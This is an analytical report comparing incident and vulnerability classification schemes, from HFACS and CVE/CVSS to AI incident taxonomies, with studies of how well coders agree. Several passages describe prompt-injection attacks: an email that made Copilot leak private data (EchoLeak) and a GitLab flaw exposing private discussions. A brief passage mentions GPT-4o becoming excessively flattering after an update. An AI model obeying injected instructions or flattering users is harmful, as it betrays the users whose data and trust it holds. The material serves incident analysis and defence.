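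The results also depend on how people investigate accidents. Ergai notes that accident reports rarely contain much about supervisors and senior management, so codes for those levels are usually rare. Yet in a study of Norwegian offshore oil and gas accidents, 74% had a contributing factor at the organizational level and only 4% at the level of unsafe acts. Norwegian oil workers may commit unusually few unsafe acts, but it is more likely that investigators looked harder at their employers. Two industries can use HFACS to classify their findings in the same way even if one investigates its accidents more thoroughly than the other.

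### How often coders agree

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014. Most reported acceptable agreement, and agreement was higher when coders had more training and the framework was closer to the original. Wiegmann and Shappell were reviewing a system they had created, so the studies that found poor agreement also deserve attention.

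According to Ergai, 11 air traffic controllers with varying amounts of training coded two incident reports in Olsen and Shorrock's 2010 test of the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS. They agreed on the category 39.9% of the time and on the most detailed codes only 19.8% of the time. When four people recoded five reports months later, they matched their own earlier categories less than half the time.

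The low agreement may not be due only to this version's changes from the original, which would be the review's explanation. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, also found low agreement among coders using the standard framework, even though Olsen had already picked the causes out of 14 reports for them. Human factors specialists did slightly worse than air traffic controllers. Both groups had taught themselves from a workbook, so poor training could also explain the result.

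Ergai's own study tested HFACS under much more favorable conditions. At the end of a two-day course, 125 safety professionals from various industries coded 95 short statements of cause, five for each of the 19 categories. The statements came from real accidents in transport, mining, hotels and other settings.

| Study | Coders | Agreement on the four levels | Agreement on categories |
|---|---|---|---|
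| Olsen | 4 air traffic controllers | 64.8% | 36.1% |
| Olsen | 3 human factors specialists | 56.4% | 34.5% |
| Ergai | 125 safety professionals | 84.8% | 68.7% |

In Ergai's study, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 for the levels and 0.67 for the categories. Krippendorff considers values of at least 0.8 reliable, while values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The published version, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), concludes that the framework is reliable, which seems generous for the categories.

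Agreement is likely to be lower in ordinary use because the test was easier than real coding. Ergai tried out the statements first and rewrote the confusing ones, whereas accident reports don't come with their causes already separated into clear sentences.

Agreement also varied widely between categories. Alpha was 0.82 for "failed to correct a known problem" but 0.46 for decision errors, 0.51 for inadequate supervision and 0.56 for skill-based errors. Coders could usually tell that an operator had made a mistake, but often disagreed about whether it was a slip or a bad decision. These errors need different remedies. A checklist may prevent slips, but it won't help much if the pilot has misunderstood the emergency.

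Coders also struggled with some statements about design. One described a plant whose poorly arranged equipment forced workers off their designated routes. About 35% of coders chose the technological environment and 29% the physical environment, while the rest were spread over ten other categories. Ergai attributes this to a lack of complex examples in the training. Nearly all the coders agreed on another statement about technology, so they can use the category consistently in at least some cases. A bad layout can be a problem with equipment, the building and management at the same time, and a badly designed AI system can also fit several categories at once.

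### The argument about nanocodes

The US military's nanocodes led to a dispute over what counts as HFACS. In a letter to the journal that published the 2015 review, Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, argued that the review had misrepresented three studies of the military version. Coders in those studies didn't agree well on which codes applied, and their overall agreement was acceptable mainly because they agreed in rejecting codes that obviously didn't.

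It is easy to see how this happens with 147 codes. Suppose two investigators each choose three codes, and none of them match. They have still both rejected 141 codes, so they agree on

$$\frac{141}{147} \approx 96\%$$

of the list while disagreeing completely about what caused the accident. Kappa would be about −0.02, or no better than chance.

Real investigators usually work in teams and have more evidence than a summary, which might help them agree on causes. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, tested this by dividing 204 trainee aviation safety officers into 30 simulated investigation boards. According to Burnham, this was one of the three studies in which agreement on the causes was still unacceptable. Burnham also reported that the air force stopped coding two of its less serious classes of ground accident in October 2015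 because the military version of HFACS was unreliable.

Shappell replied that nanocodes "are not HFACS", and that it would have been wiser to reduce their number than to discard the framework. This is a fair defence of the 19 categories. But Shappell also says that nanocodes are important for recording the details of an accident and differ considerably between industries. An airline can learn much more about what to fix from "pilot misdiagnosed engine failure" than from "decision error". So the broad categories of HFACS transfer well between industries, but each industry still writes its own most specific codes. The codes for medical devices were similarly divided into a common core and sector extensions.

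### Does the list point at people?

The psychologist Sidney Dekker made a more basic criticism in 2001. As Ergai summarises it, HFACS doesn't explain why an operator made an error, and only moves the error to somebody higher up. "Inadequate supervision" can explain as little as "pilot error" if nobody asks why the supervision was inadequate.

The list can also split up an accident that several failures caused together. In 1972 an airliner descended into the Florida Everglades at night while its crew tried to fix a burnt-out indicator light. The autopilot's altitude hold had accidentally disengaged, and nobody was watching the altitude. HFACS can code the crew's fixation on the light as a skill-based error and their failure to divide up the work as crew resource mismanagement. The 2000 version has codes for supervisors' and managers' decisions about equipment, such as a supervisor letting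 a known defect continue, but none of its preconditions describes the equipment itself. The later category for the technological environment helps, but no code records that the light, the autopilot and the crew's attention all had to fail at once.

Shappell and Wiegmann call it simplistic, "if not naive", to write accidents off as pilot error, and say that even identifying a "primary" cause is fraught with problems. The upper levels of HFACS are meant to make investigators look beyond the cockpit. A systematic review of accident studies, *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), counts HFACS among the methods that treat accidents as products of a whole system. The others include STAMP, which models how the parts of a system control one another and what feedback they receive.

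Researchers have also used statistics to answer Dekker. Ergai describes a 2006 study in which Li and Harris coded 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and found associations linking all four levels. *Examining Error Pathways* (Berry, Stringfellow and Shappell, 2010) looked for similar patterns outside aviation. Poor crew coordination was associated with both skill-based and decision errors, while violations were associated with certain supervisory failures.

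These findings may help investigators decide where to look next, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* suggests. They are weaker evidence about what causes accidents. HFACS users who find a routine violation are supposed to check whether supervisors tolerated it, so some association between violations and supervision could result from that instruction. The fact that two codes often appear together also doesn't show how one failure led to the other in a particular accident.

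### A similar framework for AI agents

HFACS assumes that a person performed the unsafe act. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files while its user is at lunch, there may be no such person, and the most relevant HFACS category might be the technological environment. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues use ideas from human factors research to describe what went wrong inside and around the agent. They sort causes into three groups:

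- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the software connecting the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation. The task may be vague, a tool may be broken or have more access than it needs, or a web page may contain hidden instructions.
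- **Cognitive errors** are failures in the agent's behaviour. They concern observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action.

Using the word "cognitive" does not imply that agents think like people. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), misunderstand subscriptions and bill customers only for the first month (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out the error handling (execution).

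Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data, without the user doing anything. The scaffolding's failure to filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving is a system factor. The malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read is a contextual factor.

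The cognitive error is harder to identify, and there isn't enough public information to determine it. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's requests, which would be a failure of understanding. Or it may have identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway, which looks more like a failure of decision-making.

An investigator would need the agent's activity logs, including the email, the prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. Records of changes to Copilot's defences would help show whether the fix was adequate. In other cases the tools matter more, and investigators would want to know which version of a tool the agent used, what access the agent had and what errors it received. Ezell and colleagues recommend including the less sensitive information in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask. But the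 logs may not last long enough. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

Even complete logs may not show how a model reached its answer, because its written reasoning doesn't always match the actual process. System factors can also combine in ways that make their individual effects hard to separate. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial alone. A list with a separate box for each change could leave out this interaction, just as HFACS can leave out the one in the Everglades crash.

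The framework also covers less of the organization than HFACS does. Its system factors include poor training data and failed filters, but it has no category for a manager who cut the testing budget or rushed a release. An investigator could use both, applying HFACS to the company's decisions.

The framework is attractive for a shared AI taxonomy because none of the three groups belongs to a particular sector. A gap in training data is the same kind of cause in a bank as in a hospital, and parts of the framework apply to AI systems that aren't agents, such as the faulty image model. But Ezell and colleagues say they haven't covered causes specific to one domain. They also cite a comparison of two crashes involving the same automated vehicle. In the first, another car had braked unexpectedly, and in the second, the vehicle had misread a stop sign. A general taxonomy could give both crashes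 the same harm code and technical cause, although the first involved detection and the second involved understanding.

Ezell and colleagues report no test of whether coders would agree on such distinctions. They accept that the line between system and contextual factors can blur, and advise putting a factor wherever it best helps people find a remedy, or in both categories. This is sensible for a single investigation, but it would make counts from different investigators hard to compare. Coding cognitive errors may be an even bigger problem, since Ergai's coders had trouble telling slips from bad decisions even when one sentence described the person's action.

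O'Connor, Walliser and Philips tested the US military's version of HFACS with 22 officers and recommended in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010) that organizations check a coding system with its intended users before adopting it widely. Checking the agent framework this way would mean giving several investigators the same logs from real incidents, letting them find the causes themselves, and measuring their agreement separately for the three groups and the finer categories.

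## CVE and CWE: naming software vulnerabilities and classifying their causes

HFACS can put two accidents in the same category, but it has no name for a particular fault that caused both. In cybersecurity, each publicly known software flaw can have its own CVE number, and a separate system, CWE, classifies the mistake behind it.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers individual vulnerabilities, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that cause them, such as failing to check a password. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs both, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors CVE. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which combines CVE numbers, CWE types and CVSS scores and adds details such as the affected products.

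### One flaw in four systems

In 2016 Google fixed a flaw in Chrome's PDF viewer. A malicious image inside a PDF could make the viewer write data outside its reserved memory, which might let an attacker run code on the user's computer. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) used this flaw to test how consistently people score severity.

| System | What it records | Entry for the Chrome flaw |
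|---|---|---|
| CVE | Which flaw it is | CVE-2016-1645 |
| CWE | The type of mistake | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write |
| CVSS | Severity | 8.8, or "high" |
| NVD | All of the above, with a description and links to advice | One public page |

CWE comes closest so far to a set of cause codes that works in every sector. A program that writes outside its memory has the same flaw in a bank as in an infusion pump, and programmers can fix it in much the same way. CWE has entries at several levels of detail. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry about language models, a "base" weakness is mostly independent of any particular technology but detailed enough to suggest specific ways of detecting and preventing it. That would be a good rule for AI cause codes too. "Decision error" in HFACS is too broad to meet it.

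However, CWE covers only part of what an accident investigator would call the cause. It has codes for flaws such as faulty memory handling, but not for management decisions such as cancelling a code review.

### Why people can share a name without sharing a classification

To fix the Chrome flaw, an administrator needs to know which versions have it and where to get the update, and can look up both by the CVE number even if analysts disagree about the severity score. Those analysts can also use the number to confirm that they are scoring the same flaw differently, when they might otherwise think they had found two flaws.

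A CVE number is most useful when many products contain the same component. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a wide range of software, received the number CVE-2021-44228. Hospitals, banks and games companies could use that number to check their systems for the flaw. If the weakness in the faulty image model had a similar number, the clinic, the carmaker and the bank could each include it in their reports, and the reports could be connected without anyone having to agree on a cause code.

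Naming a vulnerability still takes judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a problem is a vulnerability at all and whether two reports describe the same flaw. Software companies and other organisations do this as numbering authorities, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each one describes which vulnerabilities it covers. The authority usually makes the decision only once and everyone else can copy the number, whereas each new person assigning a category has to judge afresh which one applies.

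### How much scorers disagree

CVSS is meant to produce comparable scores no matter who does the scoring. Wunder and colleagues tested this with an online survey of 196 people who use it at work. Each participant scored four real flaws from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three of the eight judgements behind a score: where an attack can come from, whether the victim has to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component (called "scope").

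For the Chrome flaw, about 70% of participants said that an attack comes over the network, which matches the official guidance, and 30% said that it is local. Both answers have some logic because the malicious file arrives over the internet but does its damage once it is on the computer. Participants agreed less about scope, splitting roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. One participant said that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Agreement on scope was below 0.1 on Finn's coefficient, where 0 means that the ratings look random.

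These disagreements can change the result quite a lot. When the damage stays within the flawed component, the CVSS 3.1 score is the following sum, rounded up to one decimal place:

$$6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] \;+\; 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ are the effects on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The other letters stand for the attack vector (network or local, for example), the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and the user's involvement. For the Chrome flaw, the usual values give

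$$5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71$$

which rounds up to 8.8. A scorer who chooses "local" gets 7.8 instead. A scorer who chooses "network" but thinks the damage spreads has to use a different formula and gets 9.6, which is "critical" rather than "high".

Participants' own ratings also varied over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of the flaws they had rated before, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed level, 27 up and 24 down. This nearly even split looks more like noise than like people learning to be stricter. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Using the official documents helped, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

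The study probably overstates the usual level of disagreement, because the researchers chose judgements and flaws that experts said cause arguments. Participants also worked alone, although more than half said colleagues always or often review their scores at work. The next version of CVSS, released in late 2023, dropped scope as a separate judgement. Even so, the flaws were common types, and participants mostly found the descriptions clear.

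One participant said they had claimed that an attacker would need physical access only to lower the score for a minor problem, because they thought the calculated score was too high. This should worry anyone designing a scheme for AI incidents, because coders who already know what answer they want can choose values that produce it, and the record will look like any other.

CVSS also shows that a severity scale may have to leave out some kinds of harm to work everywhere. It measures damage to computer systems, and Wunder and colleagues cite critics who point out that it ignores the consequences for human life. A flaw in a medical device such as an infusion pump can get the same basic score as one in a photo app. Users can adjust the score to their circumstances with optional metrics, but only 55% of participants used any of these at work.

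### More flaws than NIST can process

NIST used to analyze every CVE in its database. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that a large backlog built up from early 2024. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to cover every flaw. It now concentrates on those that could do the most widespread damage, such as flaws in critical software, and lists the rest as "lowest priority". It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". That backlog never included flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, because NIST always dealt with those first. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one. This saves work but removes a second opinion on severity, which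 people often judge differently.

The backlog affects the recording of causes as well as severity. The database has two residual labels for the type of weakness, one for "other" and one for too little information, much like the codes for medical devices. NIST's announcement doesn't give the share of records under either label or with no weakness type. Organisations published 48,171 CVEs in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Even if NIST had worked only on new records that year, about 6,000 of them, or 13%, would have ended the year without the details NIST adds. Some of these would still have a weakness type, because numbering authorities can add one.

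CVE numbers remained useful even as classification fell behind. A CVE number identifies a flaw even if nobody at NIST has looked at it, so a company can use the number to find the update.

### A funding scare and a decentralized alternative

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE was about to lapse. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract late the same night. GovTech reported that the extension would last 11 months and that some of CVE's leaders had launched a foundation to make the programme independent. CISA's Matt Hartman later said the problem had been contract administration, not funding.

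The immediate danger seems to have passed. The CVE Board heard at its January 2026 meeting that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article on longform.social (2026). But whichever account of the scare is right, a system that people worldwide relied on had come within hours of losing its only major contract.

GCVE, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, is an attempt to reduce this dependence. The centre announced it on 16 April 2025, the day the contract was due to lapse. Dulaunoy (2026), in *GCVE*, who works on the project, explains the process:

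1. An organisation joins a public directory and receives its own number.
2. It assigns identifiers that begin with that number, without asking anyone's permission.
3. It publishes its records itself, in a format based on CVE's.
4. Users decide which publishers to trust and collect the records from them.

GCVE keeps existing CVE numbers under the prefix 0, so CVE-2024-3303 is also GCVE-0-2024-3303. Its records can contain corrections, translations or repair instructions as well as descriptions of flaws. Software can ignore types of record it doesn't recognise, so new types can be added without everyone having to upgrade at once. ETSI, a European standards body, has used GCVE as a model for a standard on AI incidents.

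A drawback of GCVE's independence is that several identifiers can describe different aspects of one flaw, and GCVE relies on links between records to connect them. If nobody adds a link, a user who searches for one identifier will miss the others. Counting identifiers also won't give the number of flaws. A shared AI incident scheme would have to make the same choice between a single register, which might fail, and several registers whose records might not be linked.

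In late 2026 the more pressing problem is volume. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, had forecast about 50,000 new CVEs for the year. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) put the total at over 67,000 by 18 September and expected 96,000 by the end of December. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If both totals cover the same records, the daily rate between those dates was about twice the average for the earlier part of the year. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) links the growth to AI-assisted research that finds flaws faster. The count therefore depends heavily on how hard people look for flaws, which makes it poor evidence of whether software is getting worse.

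Participants at a July conference found the workload hard to sustain, and automation had helped only a little, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). In September, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records. It suggests metrics such as how often records need correcting, but Mascellino notes that it sets no targets or deadlines.

Even simple fields can contain errors. In November, MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its own recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). MITRE blames an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. Everyone expects to be able to share a date field, and recording these times required neither a coder's judgement nor expertise in a sector.

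### Which AI flaws get a number

Under CVE's rules, a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it is a weakness in a product and breaks a security guarantee, such as keeping data confidential. Some AI flaws clearly qualify. CVE-2024-3303, for example, let an attacker obtain the contents of a private discussion on GitLab, a platform for software developers, through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a language model reads. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, lists the affected versions, so customers can tell whether they need to update.

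The GitLab record also has a CWE code for this type of flaw, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The name follows the pattern of much older entries for attacks that insert commands into a database or an operating system. CWE also has entries for failing to check a generative model's output and for recognition systems that can be fooled by small changes to an image. According to Cisco, a working group reviews proposals for AI entries, and AI is awkward to fit into CWE because traditional software usually keeps instructions apart from data, while AI systems generally don't. A programmer who sees the code for database injection knows a reliable fix, but CWE-1427 doesn't come with one.

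The faulty image model would probably not get a CVE number. Nobody has attacked it, and a wrong answer about a dim picture doesn't obviously break a security guarantee. The flaw would be a better candidate if someone had dimmed the picture on purpose to get past the bank's identity check.

Experts disagree about which AI problems should get a CVE number. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of its AI working group on this question. The group later drafted a guide for companies, and CVE Board minutes record its view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and argues that failures such as poisoned training data don't fit the definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA publishes AI models, so it would receive fewer CVEs if this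 view were adopted.

NVIDIA's argument has some merit. A CVE is most useful when there is a version to update to, and the fix for prompt injection is often a change to the application, such as giving the model access to less data. But assigning CVEs only to applications would lose the main benefit shown by the Log4j example. If one model fails in the same way in 50 products, 50 separate CVEs would be a poor way to alert the products' owners.

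Ordinary software flaws in AI products are much less controversial. A tool that runs hidden code when it loads a model file, for example, has the kind of bug that CVE and CWE have handled for decades. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates flaws in the AI supply chain from attacks on the models themselves.

### A separate channel for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs its own arrangements for reporting flaws. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than security problems, legal protection for outside researchers who follow the rules, and shared infrastructure to pass each report on to everyone the flaw affects. The main reason it gives is that some flaws carry over from one company's model to another's. If a trick gets past the safeguards of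 several chatbots, a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

This is a good argument for a separate channel, though not necessarily for a separate numbering system. Much of their proposal concerns who may report and who receives the report, and no list of categories can settle those questions. Legal protection also seems to have been important to ASRS.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers many more kinds of AI flaw than CVE, but few people have used it. It accepts problems of ethics and performance as well as security. One record describes a model that judged the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in" differently depending on whether the next word was India or Iraq. AVID also has a category for models that fail on unfamiliar data, which would suit the faulty image model well. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk,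 Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found only 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. CVE received more than 48,000 entries in 2025.

### Testing a security list on AI incidents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, maintains a list of the ten most important risks in software built on language models, ranked by expert vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the vote with records of real incidents. Lambros and Wilson lead the work on the OWASP list, so they aren't neutral, but they are unusually open about the weaknesses of their analysis.

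Lambros and Wilson labelled 6,639 records. 6,297 came from CVE and two other databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from AIAAIC, a more journalistic collection of AI harms and controversies. Three language models sorted each record into one of 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. The categories were the ten risks on the existing list, six new candidates and four narrower risks. Lambros and Wilson then estimated how often the models were wrong, corrected the counts and ranked the categories by how common the incidents seemed to be.

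The labels' precision, meaning the share of records in a category that belong there, varied widely. It was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain flaws, but 31% for exposure of a model's hidden instructions and 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which AI systems use to look up related text. Lambros and Wilson think precision depends on how clearly a category's definition distinguishes it from similar categories. For example, attackers often expose hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so the same incident can look like either.

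The incident ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance. This kappa compares two rankings of 17 categories, not two coders' readings of the same reports. The table shows the five largest differences.

| Category | Experts' rank | Incident rank | Lambros and Wilson's explanation |
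|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | Defences stop many attacks |
| Poisoning an AI's stored memory | 4 | 16 | Too new to have many public incidents |
| Attacks through an AI's tool connections | 7 | 16 | Too new to have many public incidents |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | Many deepfake stories, overlapping categories |
| Deliberate misuse of language models | 17 | 8 | Very broad definition |

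The explanations are plausible, but the figures for social harms are too weak to test them. All 323 of the dedicated precision checks were on records from the vulnerability databases. For the AIAAIC records, the statistical model started from the assumption that any precision from 0 to 100% was equally likely, or 50% on average. In 16 of the 20 categories it also assumed that the labels had caught only about 1% of the relevant harm records. Taken at face value, one AIAAIC record in such a category would stand for about

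$$\frac{0.5}{0.01} = 50$$

real incidents. A ranking that puts misinformation second may owe a lot to these assumptions.

The labels look doubtful in other ways too. The models marked 2,394 records as out of scope, and Lambros and Wilson describe these as real AI harms, such as biased hiring tools, that don't involve a flaw in a language model. But the collection contains only 342 harm records, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 must have come from the vulnerability databases. Many of these are probably software bugs whose descriptions happen to mention AI. Similarly, the deliberate misuse category has 863 records, so at least 521 of them came from databases of software flaws, which are unlikely to include misuse such as deepfakes. Lambros and Wilson also say that their base classifier never uses "out of scope", although about 38% of the records checked by hand belonged there.

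One person did that checking, on 1,200 records. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the answers, the reviewer switched to the consensus on roughly 350 records and still overruled it on 553. The reviewer may have been correcting real mistakes or deferring to the models. A second reviewer would have helped to show which.

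Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is robust, because none of the four language models they tested did better than their base classifier or would have reordered the incident ranking. But three of the four had already sorted the records, so only one was new. The test is therefore limited evidence that the incident ranking is stable, and it doesn't show that the experts are right. The combined ranking also gives the experts' vote 75% of the weight, so it was always likely to resemble the vote. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones might well do better.

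The study's best evidence about social harms is an example rather than a statistic. A deepfake video that spreads political lies belongs under misinformation, under deliberate misuse, and under bypassing safeguards through images or sound. All three categories are correct because they describe the content, the intention and the route, respectively, but a coder using the OWASP list must pick one. Recording content, intention and route as separate facets would remove this conflict without requiring a new list for politics.

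The study can't show that security categories work worse for social harms than for software flaws, because nobody measured precision on the harm records. It also can't show that a harm taxonomy would do better. To find out, two people would have to independently label the same few hundred AIAAIC records with both the OWASP list and a harm taxonomy.

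## The AI Incident Database: several taxonomies for the same incidents

The AI Incident Database's editors follow the model of CVE and give each incident a number, to which outside groups can attach their own taxonomies. Unlike the OWASP list, the database doesn't require coders to choose one label for each incident. It covers every sector, so it shows what happens when people apply the same general categories to hospitals, cars and banks.

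### From a news story to a numbered incident

McGregor, who now heads the organisation that runs the database, traces it to a 2018 spreadsheet in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one they already have. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents at about that time, and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to read.

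An incident reaches the database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved and reports it where contributors will see it. Shocking output from a US chatbot will probably be recorded if it goes viral. The database will probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, because each victim loses only a little and no journalist sees the pattern.

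The AI Incident Database is open to every sector, but it therefore covers some thinly and can miss most of what a sector's own regulator receives. Its *CSETv1 Charts* sort a few hundred incidents by sector, with only 15 in health and social work and seven in finance. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's data, although most concerned two products.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. In 2018 journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority, using a risk prediction system, had wrongly accused thousands of families, especially immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments and many fell into debt. Some lost children to foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The database treats all this as a single incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from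 the AI Incident Database*, point out that each family's loss could also be a separate incident, and that nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended.

### One scandal, three taxonomies

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* states that the database currently hosts three taxonomies and that their contributors, not the database, are responsible for them. The table illustrates how their definitions could apply to the Dutch scandal, and its entries are not the labels in the database.

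| Taxonomy | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Tangible: financial loss. Intangible: differential treatment, violation of rights |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and its technical failure | Known goal: detecting fraud. Known method: risk prediction. Potential failure: bias learned from past data |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused the problem, whether on purpose, and when | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
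| MIT domain | The type of risk | Discrimination and toxicity |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its taxonomy to identify harm consistently. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, which an outsider can verify, from intangible harm such as discrimination. It also classifies tangible harm by whether it happened, nearly happened or could have happened. When a self-driving car runs a red light, it is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a harm "issue" if the junction is empty. Hoffmann and Frase dropped this distinction for intangible harms because the reports were rarely detailed enough.

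CSET counts something as AI harm only if it wouldn't have happened without the AI's behaviour. This rule, together with CSET's definitions of harm and of AI, excludes a larger share of incidents in some sectors than in others. Of 28 transport incidents, 21 met the full definition, compared with seven of 15 in health and social work and six of 15 in education. These numbers are small, and a crash may just be easier to verify than a bad diagnosis or an unfair grade. Still, comparing sectors using only the incidents that met the definition would give different results from using all of them.

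GMF deals with causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, found that outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and often know what technology it used, but seldom know exactly why it failed. Annotators therefore mark each entry as "known" or "potential", and record their reasoning and the passage they relied on. This lets readers distinguish guesses from findings, and an editor can change a "potential" cause to "known" if an investigation later confirms it.

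However, GMF covers only technical failures. If a criminal uses a voice-cloning tool for fraud and the tool works as designed, GMF has no failure to classify. Such cases aren't rare, since the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 283 of 988 incidents under malicious actors and misuse.

The MIT taxonomies come from a repository of AI risks, and a language model applies them. Their domains describe risks rather than harms, and none is specifically for physical injury. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) therefore added a separate scale for the severity of harm, with ten categories based on CSET's. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has since added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

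The MIT domain taxonomy would give all three of the faulty image model's failures the same code, "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that perform unreliably when conditions vary. No scheme in medicine or aviation could do this. But 253 of the 988 incidents have this code, so someone looking for the model's weakness would still have to read about a quarter of the collection.

The causal taxonomy would help less, because the entry would depend on how much the reporter had found out. Its definitions count choosing poor training data as a human cause. A coder who knew only that the car had hit a cyclist would probably choose "AI", but could reasonably choose "human" after learning that the developer had trained the image model on sharp pictures.

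The taxonomies also differ in how many incidents they cover. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped, with two people coding each one. That is about a fifth of the database as of 2026. Paeth and colleagues reported GMF labels for 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database in 2024. The MIT page's counts cover 988 incidents, and the tracker now processes the whole database. Most incidents have not been hand-coded under CSET or GMF, so the database does not offer several human perspectives on every incident.

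### How well do coders agree?

CSET's team repeatedly rewrote its definitions and examples, which reduced disagreement between annotators. Paeth and colleagues attributed some of the remaining disagreement to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's incident monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded each incident independently, and the team calculated their agreement on a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes, the study's cause codes. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for flags marking a plausible worst case.

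Both alphas fall in the range that supports only tentative conclusions. Ergai's safety professionals also reached 0.67 on the HFACS categories, but they coded short prepared statements rather than real reports.

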